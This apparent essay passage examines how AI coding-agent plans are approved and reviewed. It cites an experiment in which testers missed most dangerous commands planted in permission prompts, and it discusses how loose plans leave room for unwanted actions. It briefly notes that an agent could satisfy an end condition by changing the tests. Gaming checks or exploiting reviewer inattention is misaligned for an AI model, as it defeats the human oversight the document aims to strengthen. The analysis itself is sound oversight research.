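Users seem to take plans seriously rather than approve them by reflex. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts. If every task ended with an approved plan, they would reject about 64 versions for every 100 they approved.

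But the 39% doesn't measure how well plan review works. Anthropic gives no reasons for the rejections. In Claude Code, a user who turns down a plan stays in plan mode and tells the agent what to change, so users may reject a plan for anything from a serious error to a lack of detail. The figure also doesn't count the faulty plans that users approved.

Permission prompts are also an imperfect comparison. Anthropic says that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, and a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of those too. Plans contain more decisions, and many are written for users who chose plan mode because they wanted to check the approach.

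An Anthropic experiment gives better evidence about attention, though not about plans. In it, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Testers stopped only 13.6% of these commands. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. People may be more careful in real use, since the testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose.

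These planted commands appeared in permission prompts, so the 86% miss rate may not apply to plans. People might miss fewer dangerous steps in a plan because they read one document instead of clicking through fifty prompts. They might also miss more, because a step like "clean up old branches" sounds routine, while a command to delete a production database looks dangerous. Researchers could test this by planting steps that go beyond the user's request in otherwise sensible plans and counting how many reviewers object.

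The experiment weakens the argument that loose plans can be approved because a person can catch any problem later by reviewing each command. The reviewer will probably miss a lot, especially late in a long session, so it is better to settle in the plan anything that would be hard to undo.

An approved plan is also useful after the work is done, because it gives the user a basis for objecting if the result departs from it. In the process Anthropic recommends to engineering teams, the engineer saves the approved plan in the repository, and a reviewer later checks the agent's changes against it. Teams can also track how often the final changes still match the plan.

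When the implementation departs from the plan, the team is supposed to update the plan along with the code, and Anthropic suggests an automatic check to keep the two consistent. The latest plan may then match whatever the agent did, which could undermine any check of the result against it. The process also logs each revision and who accepted it, so a user with a complaint should compare the result with the version that a person approved.

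A list of changed files shows whether the agent edited files outside the plan, but it doesn't show a deleted remote branch or a canceled job. To check steps that affect more than files, the reviewer needs a record of the agent's commands or must inspect the systems the agent acted on.

### Additions that exclude more

A short addition can make a loose step much more definite. The table starts with the loosest reading of "clean up old branches", which allows 63 results, and shows the effect of adding one sentence. In the second row, cleaning up a branch means deleting at least one of its copies.

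| Addition | Results admitted | Bits excluded | Admitted results that lose both copies of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63 | 0.02 | 16 |
| "The old branches are A and B." | 9 | 2.8 | 0 |
| "Leave C alone." | 15 | 2.1 | 0 |
| "Leave all remote copies alone." | 7 | 3.2 | 0 |
| "Finish when A and B have no local copies." | 16 | 2.0 | 4 |
| The previous three sentences together | 1 | 6.0 | 0 |

Naming the target branches avoids disputes about what "old" means. It also helps with permission checks, since many rules in Claude Code's auto mode depend on whether the user named the thing at risk. In shared temporary folders, for example, the classifier blocks deletions that select files by pattern or age, but not deletions of a specific named path. "Old branches" also seems to select by age.

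Names can go out of date, however. Salesforce warns that a plan may need adjusting if someone changes the project between approval and execution. If a colleague resumes work on A after the user approves "delete the local copies of A and B", the plan still covers A. A rule such as "delete branches with no unmerged work" would adapt to the change, but the agent has to apply it correctly, and the reviewer doesn't see the resulting list. A plan can include both the names and the condition.

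Under the permissive rule, a list of what the agent must not touch, such as the Non-Goals section in Salesforce's plans, adds one bit for each independent yes-or-no fact it contains. Under the strict rule it adds nothing, because those facts had to stay the same anyway. The list is therefore most useful when the user and the agent might disagree about whether unmentioned facts may change, which is most of the time.

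Whoever writes such a list has to think of each danger, and a reader may assume that anything missing from it is allowed. "Leave everything except the local copies of A and B unchanged" avoids both problems for the branches, but it would be too strict for a step that requires many small changes elsewhere.

An end condition helps a user check whether the agent finished the job. OpenAI's *Codex Manual* recommends including a goal, context, constraints and a "Done when" section in a request. That section might require that tests pass or that a bug no longer occurs. On its own, an end condition does little to prevent extra changes. In the table, "Finish when A and B have no local copies" still allows four results in which both copies of C are lost, much as ChatHTN's verifiers would accept extra deletions.

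An agent may also be able to satisfy a condition by changing the test. Anthropic's sample plan for engineering teams describes a feature that lets customers check the status of an insurance claim. It names the three files that will change, including the test file meant to prove the work correct. That is normal for a new feature, but someone should read the test. If the tests already exist, the plan can combine the end condition with an instruction to leave them unchanged.

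More detail doesn't always make a plan longer. "Delete the local copies of A and B and nothing else" takes one line and excludes 6 bits. Writing it requires knowing which branches the team has merged, which an agent can usually find out with read-only commands while planning. If a plan contains the word "old", the reviewer can send it back and ask for the branch names.

Nobody can specify everything in this way, and reviewers don't have to. For example, it doesn't matter which of two local copies an agent deletes first. Extra detail is more useful for targets the agent could confuse and changes that are hard to reverse. For larger changes, Cursor recommends taking extra time to make the plan precise. If the result is still wrong, it recommends rolling back the files and trying again with a more specific plan. Rolling back files won't restore a remote branch, so plans that affect anything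 outside the project's files need to be precise the first time.

### Longer tasks under the same few steps

Agents can now work longer without supervision, so each step of a plan tends to cover more actions. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that public models are improving rapidly at work relevant to AI research and development, and that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Anthropic, auto mode lets Claude Code work on its own for longer, which makes it more practical to leave a model such as Claude Opus 5 running for hours on a large task.

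If plans kept to the three to eight steps typical of Snowflake's agent, each step would cover about 8 to 20 minutes of work in a one-hour task, and between one hour and nearly three in an eight-hour task. Agents can write longer plans for longer tasks, but people then have more to read.

The permissive rule can admit a large set of results. Under it, a plan that settles $m$ of a task's $n$ independent yes-or-no facts excludes $m$ bits and leaves $2^{n-m}$ results open. A plan that settles 6 facts out of 12 leaves 64 results. If the task grows to 24 facts and the plan still settles only 6, it leaves 262,144. The strict rule would admit fewer results, but a longer task also requires more changes that the plan doesn't list.

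Auto mode, now the usual starting mode in Claude Code, encourages the agent to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions, although it still asks when the user's request explicitly relies on its asking. In many sessions, approving the plan may therefore be the last decision a person makes before the work is done.

A user can get another chance to decide by adding a stop to the plan. For the branches, the plan could have the agent list every branch it considers old and the copies it intends to delete, then wait for the user's approval. In auto mode, the classifier enforces an instruction to wait if the user states it in the conversation, and the agent can't lift it by deciding for itself that the condition has been met. The user would then approve a list of particular copies after the agent has looked at the repository but before it has deleted anything.
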